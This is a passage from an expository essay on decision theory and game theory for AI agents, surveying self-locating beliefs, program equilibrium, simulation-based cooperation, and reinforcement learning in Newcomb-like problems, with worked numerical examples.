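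Suppose the medicated Dorothea expects to always cooperate. She can model Theodora as running one copy of her on each occasion, then cooperating with probability 0.949 if the copy cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. These numbers match the level and slope of the square root when *p* is 1, but they are wrong for policies far from this one. If Dorothea never cooperated, Theodora would actually cooperate with probability 0.316, not 0.527.

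With one copy on each occasion, Dorothea thinks she is herself with probability 1/3 and a copy with probability 2/3. Intending to cooperate lowers her payoff by 1.6 if she is herself, since the medicine sometimes overrides her choice, and raises it by 1.2 if she is a copy. Her expected gain is about 0.27, so she keeps to her policy.

If Dorothea expected to follow a different policy, she would need a different model of her twin, Theodora. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a belief that the simulations depend on her policy evidentially but not causally. Theodora's behaviour might well depend on Dorothea's policy in that way, but it is less clear why Theodora's method of deciding should change with the policy Dorothea expects to follow.

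### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues also propose a rule that keeps the self-locating beliefs but drops the simulations. They call it generalised generalised thirding because it extends generalised thirding to parts of the environment that aren't copies.

The rule uses two quantities to describe how a twin's policy responds when the agent's policy shifts towards an act. These are a target policy for that act and a weight *ρ*. If the agent's policy shifts 1% of the way towards the act, the twin's policy moves *ρ*% of the way towards the target. The agent's probability of being the twin is proportional to *ρ* times the twin's expected number of decisions. When the agent considers an act on the assumption that she is the twin, she expects the twin to follow the target policy for that act. An exact copy can have a weight of 1, with the act itself as the target.

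For the medicated Dorothea, one suitable choice of weights is 0.8 for her own decision and 2 for each of Theodora's. She is then herself with probability 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, and Theodora with probability 5/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs 2. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on both occasions by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Cooperating therefore has an expected gain of 1/6.

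If the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under this rule exactly when no small shift towards any one act raises the ex ante payoff, which is the same test as for exact copies. Every optimal policy passes this test. If a simulation model exists, the agent can use the number of copies as the weight and get the same beliefs.

The weights aren't unique, because a larger weight with less extreme targets describes the same response. Dorothea's probability of being herself was 1/3 in the one-copy model and is 1/6 here, though nothing about the twins has changed. In Sleeping Beauty, people disagree about the right probability but agree on how many times she wakes, whereas here there may be no fact about how many Dorotheas there are. The rule shows that CDT can support the optimal policy, but its probabilities look more like calculating devices than beliefs about where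 one is.

### Measuring similarity with one number

Someone who builds AI agents may not know the whole dependence function. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* summarises it with a number *b* between 0 and 1. An agent considering a switch to another strategy thinks a similar agent would make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy. A strategy is a *b*-similarity equilibrium if, when everyone follows it, no agent expects to gain from such a switch. When *b* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium.

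In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If both agents cooperate, switching to defection gives an expected payoff of *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 4, so neither wants to switch if *b* is at least 1/3. If both defect, switching to cooperation gives an expected payoff of 3*b*, so each wants to switch if *b* is above 1/3.

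Language models would be exact copies only if they shared the same base model, numerical precision, prompts and surrounding software. Near-copies can still do almost as well, because the equilibria are close to optimal when *b* is close to 1. Agents can also condition their behaviour on a similarity score that they observe. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that a single such score allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting the agents read each other's code, and reports experiments in which simple machine-learning methods learned to cooperate this way.

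### Copies that share their randomness

Cooper and colleagues assume in all their results that each party randomises independently. To show what can go wrong otherwise, they use a version of the "adversarial offer", a problem Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2021. An agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or pay nothing and take neither. A predictor has already run a copy of the agent and put $3 in the box that the copy didn't take. If the copy took neither, the predictor put the $3 in a box chosen at random.

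If the agent and the copy toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random. The agent then finds the $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But if they use the same random numbers, they always pick the same box and the agent always finds it empty, so the best policy is to take neither.

CDT can't justify that policy. An agent that expects to take neither box thinks each is equally likely to hold $3, so buying one seems worth $0.50. If the agent is the copy, its choice doesn't matter, since it expects the real agent to take nothing. It therefore prefers to buy a box as long as it gives any probability to being the real agent. Changing its expectations doesn't help, because whichever box the copy is less likely to take has at least an even chance of holding the money. An operator can easily create this situation by copying a program together with its random seed.

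### Predicting a policy instead of an act

A predictor that can read the agent's code might compute the agent's probabilities directly. Imagining a set of copies that each make one random choice may then seem odd, and the agent could instead imagine being a single copy whose whole policy the predictor feeds into the dependence function.

Cooper and colleagues reject this approach because of another version of the adversarial offer. In this version, the predictor behaves as if it ran four independent copies, and it leaves both boxes empty if their choices differ. The best policy is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time, with 79% of those purchases going to the same box. Suppose the agent favours box 1. If it is real, the money is more likely to be in box 2. If it is the imagined copy, a policy of always taking box 2 would make the predictor put the money in box 1, which the real agent favours.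 Either way, the agent wants to switch to box 2, so the optimal policy isn't ratifiable. It is ratifiable if the agent imagines being one of four copies.

### Predictors with a sharp threshold

The most serious failure arises when a tiny change in the agent's policy causes a jump in the prediction. Suppose an agent has a bottle of wine. Yesterday, a predictor determined whether the agent had any chance of drinking it, and poisoned the wine if so. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The ex ante optimal policy is never to drink, because even a one-in-a-million chance of drinking means the wine is poisoned.

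Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. It might be in the predictor's position, but poisoning the wine would make no difference because nobody is going to drink it. It might be the real agent with good wine, in which case drinking gains 1. It can't be the real agent with poisoned wine, because that never happens under this policy. So it prefers to drink, and the optimal policy isn't ratifiable.

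Cooper and colleagues prove that this result holds for every theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two conditions. First, the agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must think that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to do it. Second, the agent must give zero probability to positions that can't occur under the policy it expects to follow.

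Dropping the second condition would let the agent worry about poisoned wine, but it causes a problem in other cases. Suppose a near-copy uses the agent's probability rounded down to the nearest percent. The payoffs can then vary within a range without changing which policies are optimal. Self-locating beliefs aren't supposed to depend on payoffs, so for a randomised optimal policy to be ratifiable throughout that range, the agent would have to believe that its act made no difference. It would then accept every other randomised policy too.

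A jump in the predictor's forecast isn't always a problem. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises, so its forecast also jumps. But an agent that expects to take one box can still think that, if it is in the predictor's position, taking both would empty the box and cost the real agent $1,000,000. In the wine problem, by contrast, the predictor's act matters only if the agent drinks, and the agent expects not to drink.

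A predictor that relies on test runs can't behave like the one in the wine problem. If it runs one copy of the agent and poisons the wine when the copy drinks, the agent's best policy is to drink about 0.5% of the time. If it runs 100 copies and any of them drinking triggers the poison, the best policy is to drink about once in 20,000 times. Both policies are ratifiable, because a finite number of tests can always miss a sufficiently rare act. To tell a tiny probability from zero, the predictor has to inspect the program itself, like a security reviewer who rejects any code that could run a forbidden command.

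## Modelling agents that read or run each other

So far, only one side has predicted the other. But two AI agents may each be able to read the other's code, so each could predict the other. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists this among the ways AI agents could differ from human players, because it allows commitments that people can't make. It also makes prediction circular. If Ann's program acts on a forecast of Bob's program, and Bob's acts on a forecast of Ann's, each forecast depends on the other and neither can be settled first.

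Game theorists avoid the circularity by treating the people who submit the programs as the players and the programs as their strategies. The rules give each program the other's code before it acts. A player who considers submitting a different program takes the other program as fixed, so this is an ordinary game. The other program's action can still depend on which program the player submits, because a fixed program can act differently when it reads different code.

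### A program that cooperates with its copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds on a point from John von Neumann's early work on computers, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose Ann and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

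The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium among submitted programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium. Caspar Oesterheld says in the podcast interview *49* (Filan, 2026) that this setting was first proposed around 1984 and then reinvented about three times, and that the early papers all found the same copy-checking program.

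The argument for submitting this program relies only on CDT, because the text Ann submits causally affects what Bob's program does. The argument applies to Ann's choice but not to her program, which just compares two files without calculating payoffs. Kovarik and colleagues note that work on program games usually treats only the people who submit programs as rational players.

Owners also need a reason to reveal their code. A charity that uses an AI system to decide its grants might publish the code so that other donors can make their gifts depend on it. Trading firms already use programs that compete with each other, but Oesterheld points out that they keep the code secret because one firm's gain is largely another's loss.

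### What programs can enforce

Tennenholtz extends the copy-checking idea to any game with finitely many strategies. Each player has a threat point, which is the most she can get when the others choose strategies that minimize her payoff. He proves that a set of payoffs can arise in program equilibrium exactly when the players could reach it by choosing strategies independently and each player gets at least her threat point. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

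To prove it, Tennenholtz has all the players submit the same program. It contains each player's part in an agreed plan and, for each player, the strategies the others would use to hold her to her threat point. The program looks up which player it is acting for and compares the text of the other players' programs with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the plan. If one differs, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted that program.

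The theorem allows unfair outcomes as well as good ones. Oesterheld gives an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first expects 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program defects against any other text, which would leave the first with at most 1, each player's threat point in this game.

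Suppose again that the predictor in Newcomb's problem gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem then allows program equilibria in which the agent averages any amount from $1,000 to $1,000,500. In one that gives the agent $1,000,500, its program tosses a fair coin to decide between one box and two, and the predictor's program fills the box only if it reads that exact text. The predictor is right half the time and can't do better, since nobody can forecast a fair coin. The agent can't do better either, because it would find the box empty if it submitted any other program. Since the equilibria vary so widely, recasting the problem as a game doesn't settle what the agent should choose.

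### Punishments that hurt the punisher

Program equilibrium allows more outcomes than CCBR, which assumes each player believes the others would stay rational whatever that player did. For example, suppose two players each announce a number. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Under CCBR, both players can only announce the highest number allowed. In a program equilibrium, both can announce 2, by submitting a program that announces 2 if the other program's text is the same and 1 if it isn't. Each player then gets 2, and anyone who submits a different program gets at most 1.5.

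This punishment hurts whoever carries it out, so CCBR excludes it. In the program game, Bob chooses only which text to submit. The punishment is part of the text, so he never has to decide whether to announce 1. If Ann submits the same text, the punishment never takes effect and Bob loses nothing by including it, so submitting the text is rational.

If Bob could read Ann's program and then choose a number himself, his threat would not be credible, just as a predictor can't credibly threaten to leave the box empty for someone it has just seen take one box. Program equilibrium therefore suits an agent that nobody can overrule after submission. CCBR is a better model if the owner can step in before the agent acts against the owner's interests.

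Halpern and Pass also point out that everyone in a program game knows everyone's program, whereas translucent players need only have beliefs about how others would react. They add that research on program games has looked only for counterparts of Nash equilibrium, and they think it is unclear how to define common belief in rationality for these games.

### Proofs in place of matching texts

Copy-checking is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one of the two programs makes the programs defect against each other. The same happens if Ann writes "if the texts are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and Bob writes "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Unless Ann and Bob agree on the exact text in advance, both probably get 1.

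Looser checks on a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a programming tournament from about 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected.

A more robust approach is to search for a proof about what the other program will do. One program in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Two copies of this program can find the proof even if the spacing in their source code differs, since both halves of the implication describe the same behaviour.

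Another program cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can check this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Andrew Critch showed that a version of the argument still works when each program searches only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length.

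The same argument would make the programs defect if they instead looked for a proof of mutual defection and acted on it, so the programmer has to know which outcome to look for. Proofs may also be impractical when the other agent is a large neural network, because it is hard to tell from the network's code how it will act.

### Running the other program

A program can predict what another will do by running it, even if nobody understands its code. The obvious rule is to run the other player's program against one's own and copy its move. If Ann and Bob both submit programs that follow this rule, Ann's program runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on without end.

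Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) fixes this with one extra line. With a small probability *ε*, the program cooperates without running anything. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/*ε* runs, or 20 if *ε* is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players are certain to cooperate. The program works like tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

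This is an equilibrium if *ε* is below one half. If Bob submits Oesterheld's program and Ann's program cooperates against it with probability *c*, Bob's program cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*c*. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if the other cooperates, so Ann's expected payoff is 1 − *c* + 2(*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*c*). When *ε* is below one half, this rises with *c*, so she does best to cooperate every time. If *ε* is 5%, a program that always defects gets her 1.1 instead of 2.

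Ann can't gain by writing a program that cooperates only when Bob's program is testing it. Her program gets the same input in the test as in the real game, so it can't distinguish the two. Changes to her code that don't affect its behaviour don't affect the outcome either. Oesterheld's program even cooperates with the program that searches for a proof of cooperation. Löb's theorem applies again because Oesterheld's program always cooperates if the proof-searcher does.

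### When simulation falls short

The extra line doesn't work as well with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − *ε*, the simulations multiply faster than they end. With *ε* at 5%, the process stops only about 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program first draw a random "time step". If it draws step one, it acts immediately. If it draws a later step, it runs all the programs at each earlier step and responds to the resulting history. It places them at earlier steps by giving them a shortened copy of its list of random numbers.

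If all the programs can read one shared list of random numbers, these simulations give a full folk theorem. Any feasible payoffs above everyone's threat points can be achieved in equilibrium, including those that require a joint coin toss. Cooper and colleagues show that some of these payoffs can't be achieved if each program has only private random numbers.

Their example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate can defect and take 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperate. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, the lawyer enforces an even split, which leaves everyone with 9 after the fee. One pirate acting alone can't stop a defector.

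Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. With private random numbers, each of the others can respond in at most about three-quarters of its runs, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so in only nine-sixteenths of cases, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, he averages about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. With shared random numbers, the others could both hire a lawyer in the same runs.

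Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by simulation can't keep the pirates cooperating without shared randomness, given a mild condition that stops programs from deliberately running forever. Tennenholtz's copy-checkers can, because they see in every run whether another program's text is different. The Prisoner's Dilemma above doesn't require shared randomness. When each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, private randomness is enough to sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by acting independently and that are above their threat points.

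### Recursive joint simulation

Kovarik and colleagues consider a device that simulates both agents together and shows the result to both. Using it once doesn't help the agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. Agents who haven't watched one know that they are simulated, but since the real agents will defect regardless, their behaviour doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

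Now suppose the simulated agents have the same device, as do the agents they simulate, and so on. Each attempt to start a simulation fails with probability *r*, say 1%. The agents at the deepest level then act without having seen anything. The pair above watches them and acts, the next pair watches both of those rounds and acts, and so on up to the real agents, who act last. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs, but every agent, real or simulated, cares only about those payoffs. An agent can't tell how many levels are above it.

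This is a repeated game in reverse, with the deepest simulation as the first round and reality as the last. The real agents act in round *k* if the device has agreed *k* − 1 times and then refused, which has probability (1 − *r*)^(*k* − 1) × *r*. In an infinitely repeated game with discount factor *δ*, where each round counts *δ* times as much as the one before, round *k* has (1 − *δ*)*δ*^(*k* − 1) of the total weight. The two expressions are equal when *δ* = 1 − *r*, so every combination of strategies then has the same expected payoffs in both games. For example, a refusal chance of 1% corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99.

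The agents can now use grim trigger, a strategy in which an agent cooperates if it has seen no defection in any simulation and defects otherwise. If both agents follow this strategy, each gets 2. If Ann defects, she gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if *r* is at most one half. With a refusal chance of 1%, defecting is worth only 1.02.

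The equivalence implies a folk theorem like the one for repeated games, which makes extortion possible. Ann's agent could demand that whenever the number of simulations they have seen is a multiple of ten, it defects and Bob's cooperates, and threaten to defect forever if Bob's agent doesn't comply. With a refusal chance of 1%, Ann then expects about 2.1 and Bob about 1.8. Bob is better off accepting, since permanent defection would give him only 1. Ann could demand much more, as long as Bob still expected more than 1.

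Kovarik and colleagues think the device would usually make everyone better off in practice. People have to hand their decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and they would probably do so only if they expected to do better than in the original game. This protects Bob from getting less than 1, but not from an unfair deal.

A known limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the device agrees to run a simulation 80% of the time but never runs more than three. The real agents then see none, one, two or three simulations with probabilities of 20%, 16%, 12.8% and 51.2%. Agents who see three know they are real, so they defect. Agents who see two know that anyone above them will defect, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies at every level down to the deepest.

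### The same game from inside

An agent that has seen five simulations, all cooperative, doesn't know whether there is another level above it, because that depends on whether the device would have refused once more. It assigns probability *r* to being real and 1 − *r* to being simulated. If it is real, defecting gains it 1. If it is simulated, the agents above will see the defection and defect, so its real counterpart gets 1 instead of 2. The agent should therefore cooperate if *r* is at most one half, the same condition found from outside.

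Halfing and thirding give the same probabilities here, because an agent that has counted the simulations below it can't face the same decision twice. For example, only one pair in each run of the game counts exactly five simulations below it.

CDT also recommends cooperating, because a simulated agent's choice affects what the real agents see and do. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with superrationality, where nobody observes the choice and the case for cooperating depends on accepting one-boxing.

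The agents must still be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob each authorise a trusted third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts from earlier simulations and outputs a donation. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her own computer and donates the amounts from the final run. The programs receive only lists of numbers, so they cannot tell which run is real. If the programs needed access to their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

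### Paying to simulate the other player

A player may also be able to choose whether to simulate another player. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) treats this as an extra move with a cost. In its example, Alice has $100,000 and can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the full $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. Each cell gives Alice's gain or loss and then Bobble's.

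| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away | $0; $0 | $0; $0 |
| Trust the AI | $25,000; $25,000 | −$100,000; $150,000 |
| Simulate, then trust only a cooperator | $18,000; $25,000 | −$7,000; $0 |

If Alice cannot simulate Bobble, she walks away. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she would have no reason to pay for the simulation. In the cooperative equilibrium, both therefore randomise. Bobble defects 7% of the time, so the expected loss that simulation prevents equals its cost. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating, so Bobble is indifferent between a certain $25,000 from cooperating and a one-in-six chance of $150,000 from defecting. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. There are still equilibria in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

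In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice simulates Bobble five times in six whatever simulation costs, because her rate depends only on how tempted Bobble is to defect. Bobble's rate of defection is proportional to that cost. At $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, the equilibrium disappears because Alice would do better to walk away. Likewise, when the Newcomb predictor pays a small cost to look, its rate of looking depends on the agent's temptation, and the agent's rate of two-boxing depends on the cost.

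Kovařík and colleagues prove that the example generalises. If the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player, and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, then some equilibrium with simulation is better for both players than any equilibrium without it.

In other games, simulation can hurt. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. It can also harm both players. Suppose two partners would each earn 100 from a business, but one must protect the proceeds with a password. If the other can simulate her choice of password and steal the money, she will refuse to start the business. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that working out whether simulation would help is computationally hard in general.

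Their results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the outcome of any randomising. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines games without this assumption. A trust game from Cooper and colleagues shows why the assumption matters, even when simulation is free. Alice can keep $3 or send it to Bob, which doubles it to $6. Bob's program then either returns $4 or keeps everything. If Alice's program runs Bob's once, with different random numbers from the real run, and sends the money only if the simulated Bob shares, Bob does best to share 75% of the time. He then gets $2.25 on average, compared with $2 if he always shared, and Alice averages $3, the same as if she had kept her money. If her program runs his twice and sends the money only if he shares both times, Bob does best to share always, and Alice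 gets $4.

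## Checking what a learning agent converges to

The programs in the previous section follow rules written in advance. An agent can also learn its policy by trial and error, without representing a predictor or another player. It tries actions, records the rewards, and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. It may not settle on a policy, and if it does, that policy may or may not match the solution of a game.

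### When rewards depend on the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, start with a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. The car will probably find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer trips. But if a whole fleet then drives carefully every day, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars off. Trips get even longer and some of the safety benefit disappears, so the random trials were a poor guide to how careful driving would work as a policy.

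In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and smaller prizes. Taking one box pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both pays 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing then earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10*p*. Averaged over both actions, the policy earns 5 + 5*p*, so the optimal policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10.

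A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. In this problem, it finds that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing whatever *p* has been, so it takes both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers the average reward from both actions equally and leaves the gap at 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes, for a reward of 5.

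Bell and colleagues prove a general rule that covers this case. Suppose the learner's estimates become accurate for whatever policy it converges to, and its probability of taking the action with the highest estimate approaches 1. Then it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. If another action were better under the final policy, the learner's estimate for that action would eventually be higher, and it would move away from the policy. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in their Newcomb problem, so the learner can't converge to the optimal policy.

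A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition because there is only one action to compare. Such a learner could stay at the optimum, but only because it never learns that taking both boxes would yield 15.

### What the predictor reads and which runs count

The learner's failure depends on the predictor responding to the policy. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor instead forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't make itself harder to predict by randomising. If the predictor is accurate enough, the learner earns more on average when it takes one box, so it learns to do that, as EDT recommends. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly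 while its source code reveals the probabilities.

What the agent learns also depends on which runs it learns from. Suppose the predictor runs one copy of the agent before each real choice, and training credits the final payoff to both decisions. One-boxing then earns $499,500 more on average than two-boxing, so the agent learns to take one box. This is the same gain as in a CDT calculation for an agent equally likely to be the copy or the original. Averaging over all runs weights each position by how often it occurs, as thirding does. If training uses only the real runs, the agent learns to take both boxes.

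### Learning that never settles

Bell and colleagues take another example from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death will come for a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and will go there. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 has an expected value of 5, and this policy is both optimal and the only ratifiable one.

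A common kind of learner, *ε*-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value except in a small fraction of random trials. It never mixes evenly, so it can't converge to any policy here. While the learner mostly stays in Damascus, Death mostly waits there, so the learner's few trips to Aleppo go well and it eventually switches to Aleppo. Death then mostly waits in Aleppo, and the learner eventually switches back. Even if the learner divides its time evenly in the long run, Death can predict where it will probably be on any given day, so the learner earns far less than 5.

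A softmax learner varies its probabilities smoothly with its estimates, so it can learn to mix between actions. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, which makes going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time both optimal and ratifiable. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they constructed another problem, with three actions, where a softmax learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy there is to choose each action equally often, and once the learner departs slightly from that policy, its updates move it further away.

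Bell and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors combines both kinds of failure. The opponent plays each action with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock is optimal, because every round is then a draw. But paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock, so the learner moves to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each action with equal probability, which is worth −3 on average. They conjecture that neither kind of learner settles in this game. In their simulations of *ε*-greedy learners, the agent kept switching between actions in cycles that grew longer.

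### Why some of these problems are awkward to model as games

When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent that always copies its policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. So Nash equilibrium describes where a value-based learner can settle, even though the two policies are perfectly linked. This is because the learner compares actions while its policy, and therefore the opponent's, stays nearly fixed. Fictitious play, where players respond to the past frequencies of one another's actions, behaves similarly. It can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and in some games it doesn't converge.

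Bell and colleagues think that some Newcomblike decision processes don't fit comfortably into game theory. The natural candidate is a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a strategy and the others choose their best responses. With a self-driving car, for example, the manufacturer would commit first and human drivers would respond. But in a Newcomblike decision process, the environment can respond to the policy in any way, not just with a best response. This matters for the car because most people probably don't reason rationally about rare, serious events such as crashes, and they rely on a simplified picture of how the car behaves. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that games have the advantage of providing recommendations for several agents at once.

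A modeller could avoid the objection by writing the drivers' responses into the rules, as with the mechanical predictor that always follows its signal. If the agent's first move in this game is to choose a policy, its best choice is the ex ante optimal policy. The game could therefore help the manufacturer choose a policy, but it would wrongly predict what a value-based learner does in Newcomb's problem.

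Learning the value of whole policies avoids this mismatch. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that do this usually converge to the best policy among those they consider. The approach is difficult in practice because there are many more policies than actions.

### Planning for the worst

Infra-Bayesian agents also evaluate policies, but they don't assign a probability to everything they are unsure about. Such an agent can keep a set of possible environments without assigning them probabilities, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them. After an observation, it keeps track of the value of the possibilities it has ruled out, so its later choices agree with the plan it judged best at the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents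 the first working version, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes.

In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process sets new probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Each comparison agent was a Bayesian certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian who considered all the combinations equally likely would also choose the second.

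The other slot machine has one arm that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another that does so with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. The better arm sometimes costs 1,000 in a "risky" world but never in a "safe" one. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability for it, and either take the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or act on a hypothesis drawn at random according to their beliefs ("Thompson sampling"). Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than someone who knows the true world.

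| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, believes 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, believes 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy, believes 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, believes 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
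| 1% | Greedy, believes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, believes 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian who is almost certain of the wrong thing, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with accurate beliefs. Its caution leads to high regret when the world is usually safe. Each choice of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. These results concern robustness to mistaken beliefs, and neither slot machine contains a predictor of the agent.

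Aryal and colleagues include a predictor in their version of Newcomb's problem. The opaque box contains $10 if it is full, and the transparent box contains $1. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, *p*. If its accuracy is *α*, it predicts one-boxing with probability (2*α* − 1)*p* + (1 − *α*). One-boxing is better when *α* is above 0.55, the threshold Neal gives for a prize ten times the sure amount. The learning agent found the better policy at every accuracy tested.

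But this agent didn't have to learn anything, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy. It only compared a list of candidate policies. Since the agent has no uncertainty about the environment, planning for the worst case doesn't change its choice, and any agent that compares policies by their ex ante value would choose the same way. Aryal and colleagues conclude that the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms CDT and one-boxes for a better reason than EDT does, but they argue for this without simulating agents that follow either theory. Their experiment shows that the agent can represent a predictor problem, whereas Bell and colleagues' result concerns an agent that has to learn one from its rewards.

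### Agents that predict their own actions

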